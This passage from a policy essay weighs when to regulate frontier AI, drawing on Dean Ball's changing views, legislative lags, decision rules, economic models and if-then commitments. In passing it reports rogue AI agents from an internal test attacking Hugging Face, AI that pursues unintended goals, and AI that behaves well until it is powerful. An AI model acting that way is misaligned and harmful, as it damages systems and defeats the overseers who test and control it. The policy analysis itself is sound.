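He found the leap fairly believable, since a model that becomes able to help with cyberattacks may be able to help with very damaging ones. He doubted that the models would be uncontrolled, because companies can monitor how customers use them and cut off anyone who misuses them. He flatly rejected the idea that governments would be indifferent. They had taken control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and he thought the Defense Production Act would let the US government seize every leading AI company's computers.

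But even governments that take the risk seriously can act too late. California took 359 days from the introduction of SB 53 to the start of its duties, which is short enough for an 18-month window but not a six-month one. New York took 667 days, which is too long for either. Given Ball's own estimate of the window, waiting works only if legislators start at the first sign of danger and move as fast as California did, or if officials already have a power they can use.

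### How Ball's position changed

Ball wrote in 2024 that he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk came soon, and he has supported more regulation as models have improved. In September 2025, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he supported SB 53 because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had impressed him. He still opposed large, ambitious rules because he thought regulation "invites path dependency" and could lock society into an arrangement nobody would have chosen with better information.

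Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026, doubted that officials could design safety standards that would improve on what the companies were already doing, but it did want somebody to check whether companies followed their own safety plans. Investors trust a company's accounts because independent auditors examine them, and the essay expected AI companies to need similar audits within a year or two.

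Events in June 2026 tested his 2024 prediction. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight that month, including the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Officials were plainly not indifferent, but they imposed those controls with about 90 minutes' notice, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Staff at the government's AI testing centre were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

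Ball had therefore been right that the government would react quickly to evidence, but the reaction wasn't better targeted. He partly blamed officials and their allies who had spent the previous year dismissing catastrophic risk. He now wanted Congress to adopt the states' transparency rules nationally. He also wanted private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, to examine the largest developers. He conceded that these auditors would at first only check whether companies followed their own plans, but wrote that "we do not have much time".

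On 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, Ball joined OpenAI to lead a team on frontier AI policy. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he wrote that he would not need the company's approval to publish his articles, though his employer has an interest in how governments respond. His essay on the attack, Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, called the agents rogue but not "sovereign". They had not copied themselves to other computers, so staff could have stopped them by cutting the power. He expects that there will eventually be agents nobody can switch off.

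By September, Dean Ball was open to slowing AI down. In an interview, Berruezo's *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (2026), he said he had signed a letter asking governments to work out how they could slow development if they wanted to. He suggested slowing advances in intelligence for six to twelve months while researchers made models easier to monitor, but warned that a badly designed power to slow AI could become a "hugely tyrannical power grab". Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wrote that week that experts could no longer give robust guarantees, or soon would be unable to, that frontier systems wouldn't do dangerous and unpredictable things.

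Ball recommended roughly this approach in 2024, when he argued for waiting for evidence and then acting on it. The evidence persuaded him, but by early December Congress had not passed a law. California had passed SB 53, which built on work that followed the veto of SB 1047, the bill Ball had called premature. An early attempt at regulation can therefore shorten the lag for a later law even if the attempt fails.

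### The case for acting without exact odds

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that legislators don't need precise probabilities before they regulate. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, was answering the computer scientists who write *AI Snake Oil*, who think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. He points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks. He accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these, but considers this a difference of degree.

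For such cases Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst result of regulating AI is slower innovation and the worst result of leaving it alone is human extinction, maximin means regulating, however uncertain the odds. He applies the rule only when the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial, since otherwise people could use it to ban almost anything.

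Tokson supports that condition with a survey in which, he writes, a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. "A majority" is therefore generous, but the reported risk is still very large. Tokson adds that the experts had grounds for their estimates, since AI already beats people at some narrow tasks, existing systems sometimes pursue goals their designers didn't intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

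Maximin is meant to avoid comparing probabilities, but it is less helpful when every option has a terrible worst case. Ball thinks bad regulation has one too, because it could leave the most powerful AI in the hands of the government and a few companies. Someone who believes that regulation could lead to a permanent dictatorship, and that a lack of regulation could lead to extinction, still has to compare how likely each is.

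Tokson's more modest claim, that uncertainty alone isn't a reason to wait, holds up better. Legislators will never get exact odds for an event that has no precedent. But this doesn't show that any particular rule is worth having, and Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if legislators judged that the benefits it would impede outweighed the harms.

### How long the warning lasts

Waiting is safe only if persuasive evidence arrives more than *L* + *I* before the last moment when rules could still help. Ball's 2024 case for waiting depends on having that much warning, and the case for acting early is strongest if takeoff lasts only a few months.

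Investigating an incident also takes up some of the warning period. METR and others published detailed reports on the July attack about six weeks after it began, and until then people could interpret it to fit what they already believed. According to Lawfare, Hugging Face's chief executive found it "mind-blowing" that AI had done all this on its own, while people worried about extinction felt vindicated. A law written in July would have rested largely on guesses. Legislators who wait for evidence so that they can write a well-targeted law also have to wait for the investigation.

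### How hard a bad law is to undo

The other half of Ball's argument assumes that a mistaken law will last. But AI rules have been fairly easy to weaken or remove so far, as Biden's executive order, Colorado's AI Act and the EU's high-risk duties show.

A federal statute would be harder to change than an executive order, because repealing it, like passing it, would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. A repeal can also come too late to undo a law's effects. Ball's example is AI that anyone can download and modify, which he thinks might prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful. If early rules drove its developers out of business, lifting the rules years later might not bring them back.

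Executive orders can also have lasting effects. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, observes that governments often partly reverse their hurried restrictions on AI, "but something usually sticks", and that control over the technology keeps moving towards the state. Waiting for a crisis may increase this danger, because frightened officials with no suitable law will use whatever powers they already have.

### What economic models assume about learning

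In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether it is dangerous. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it. They conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, and usually faster as time passes without a disaster.

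A simplified version shows why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is the dangerous kind, and dangerous AI reveals itself at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. After *t* years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.2 × e^(−0.5*t*) / (0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−0.5*t*))

The chance that AI is dangerous falls to about 8% after two years and 2% after five. Suppose an industry gains 1 unit a year from using AI and loses *D* units if the danger appears while it depends on AI. Adopting AI is worthwhile once the yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly loss, which is the chance that AI is dangerous × 0.5 × *D*.

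| Loss if disaster strikes (*D*) | Chance of danger at which adoption pays | When to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years of gains | 20% | Immediately |
| 20 years of gains | 10% | After 1.6 years |
| 40 years of gains | 5% | After 3.1 years |
| 100 years of gains | 2% | After 5.0 years |

An advertising agency could adopt the technology at once, while the operator of a power grid should wait. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because society would have more to lose from a technology it couldn't abandon.

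The calculation treats each quiet year as evidence of safety, which makes sense only if the technology stays much the same. Two safe years with the chatbots of 2024 are weak evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would be safe. If the danger became visible at a rate of only 0.05 a year, perhaps because the AI behaved well until it was powerful, society would learn little by waiting, since five quiet years would lower the chance of danger only from 20% to 16%.

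In this simplified version, people also learn at the same speed whether or not they use AI. Ball disagrees, arguing that companies can find out which safeguards work only by releasing models to large numbers of people, so slower adoption would also mean slower learning. Limits on adoption have another weakness as a defence against loss of control, because a model can do harm before anybody adopts it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test.

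Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) deals with development instead of adoption. A company learns privately about a technology's benefits and harms as it develops it, and repeatedly decides whether to continue. The regulator can't see what the company has learned and doesn't know what it is likely to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best guaranteed result across these possibilities. That rule leaves development untaxed up to a hard limit and stops it there.

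Below the limit, the company can still respond to bad news. The limit guards against a company that keeps going because a long run of slightly encouraging results has made it gradually more optimistic. If the regulator also learns, the best limit changes with what it knows, so a safe generation of models might justify raising it.

This result assumes that the regulator can stop development at the limit and that the limit comes before any irreversible harm. No American regulator clearly has that power over frontier AI. An adaptive limit also requires officials who understand the evidence they receive. If they learn about internal models from a confidential summary every three months, as California's law normally requires, they may raise or lower the limit too late.

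Both models set limits while people are still uncertain and relax them as good news arrives, so neither supports waiting for proof of harm before setting any limits. Whether this approach suits AI depends on whether the good news is informative and whether the limits can be maintained.

### If-then commitments and their triggers

Legislators have an option between strict rules today and no rules, which is to pass a rule now that applies only under certain conditions or from a later date. An if-then commitment, for example, requires a developer to take a specified precaution if a model reaches a specified capability. People who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on the response, so the rule can be ready before anyone is alarmed. Passing the rule early removes most of the legislative lag and part of the wait for a triggering event.

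Company safety frameworks already contain such commitments, and the July attack showed how one can fail. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer asked OpenAI whether the model behind the attack qualified, since it had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw (*A big week for AI denialism*). OpenAI did not answer at the time but said it was conducting a review. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model, and it released the model two days later.

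The Critical level covers models that can break into many well-defended systems. One attack doesn't prove that ability, so OpenAI may have had a good case that its model hadn't reached the level. But the company was judging whether it had to stop its own work. A law could give that decision to an outside evaluator and require precautions while it and the company disagree.

A trigger also has to come early enough for the rule to take effect before models become dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches one working year, or 2,000 hours, and horizons double every four months. If the rule takes a year to implement, three doublings will happen in that time, so the trigger has to be an eighth of the dangerous level, or 250 hours. If implementation takes as long as New York took to get from a bill to binding duties, the trigger has to be about 45 hours. METR's earlier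 task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so if a legislature had chosen either figure in early 2026, nobody could have reliably checked whether a model had reached it.

Computing power is easier to measure, but Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls thresholds based purely on it arbitrary because they don't measure actual risk. OpenAI has also asked for national rules based on capability. Lehane (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that these rules should be mandatory and that action mattered more than "policy perfection".

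Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies instead of setting thresholds for models. The law could then cover a developer's internal work as well as the models it sells. Ball thinks models may eventually change every day and differ between users, which would make it hard for a regulator to tell which one had passed a test. Regulators could identify the companies by their research spending, which firms already track for tax purposes. This approach would miss a small company that copied a dangerous capability cheaply, so it still needs some rule based on what a model can do.

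### Start dates and expiry dates

Illinois set a fixed date for requiring independent audits of AI developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission these audits from 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Auditors therefore have almost 18 months from the signing to prepare. In one pilot with Google, evaluators have already tried a method that hides their test prompts from the company.

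Passing a law with a delayed start date settles the politics early, so the legislative lag is over before the duty is needed. The delay can also shorten the wait between the start date and useful enforcement, if somebody uses it to prepare. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules, which lists duties that have to be carried out in order and have prerequisites the proposal doesn't state. Evaluations and audits come late in that order. If nobody builds what they depend on, legislators may have to postpone the start date, as the EU did with its high-risk duties.

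The capability a law is meant to address may also arrive before the law's duties take effect. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before Illinois' first mandatory audits. Legislators could reduce this risk by making a duty start on a fixed date or when a model reaches a stated capability, whichever comes first.

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. It can help a law pass sooner by winning over people who would oppose a permanent one, and it limits the damage from a bad law. But a law may lapse while it is still needed, or become permanent despite its expiry date. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in 2004. In 2006 it made 14 of the 16 temporary powers in the PATRIOT Act permanent. An AI safety law with a three-year limit could lapse during takeoff, when legislators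 would have little time to debate it again.

### Powers in reserve and drafts for a crisis

A reserve power lets officials act in an emergency without waiting for a new law, but it speeds up implementation only if they also have the staff, tests and information to use it. In 2024, Ball counted on the Defense Production Act as such a power. In June 2026, officials used export controls instead and had no published standard for deciding when to lift them.

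The informal alternative gives companies even less certainty. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request to Anthropic that had no legal backing. Officials had no specific authority to block a model's release and no clear threshold for doing so, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Trump's June executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the order created the framework for a mandatory system anyway.

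A law written to let officials stop a model could specify what evidence they need and how long an order lasts, as the FRONTIER Act would. Those limits would address some of Ball's fear of a power grab. But officials may still not use the power, because having a law may not make them less reluctant to stop a profitable model.

Legislators can also keep a complete draft ready until a crisis produces enough votes to pass it. This removes most of the drafting time but doesn't shorten the implementation lag unless the draft relies on an existing regulator. A short text helps. TheZvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the AI Kill Switch Act as 15 pages long, compared with 269 for the House package from June. But the Act might not cover the incident that prompted it. Reviewers could find such gaps by testing a draft against several hypothetical incidents before a real one creates pressure to hurry.

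A weak law can also block a stronger one. The freeze on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have removed nearly all state rules aimed at AI without replacing them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. The institute expects that any later attempt will need to include substantive federal rules to have a realistic chance of passing. If those federal rules imposed only modest duties, the country could end up with weaker rules than California, New York and Illinois already have.
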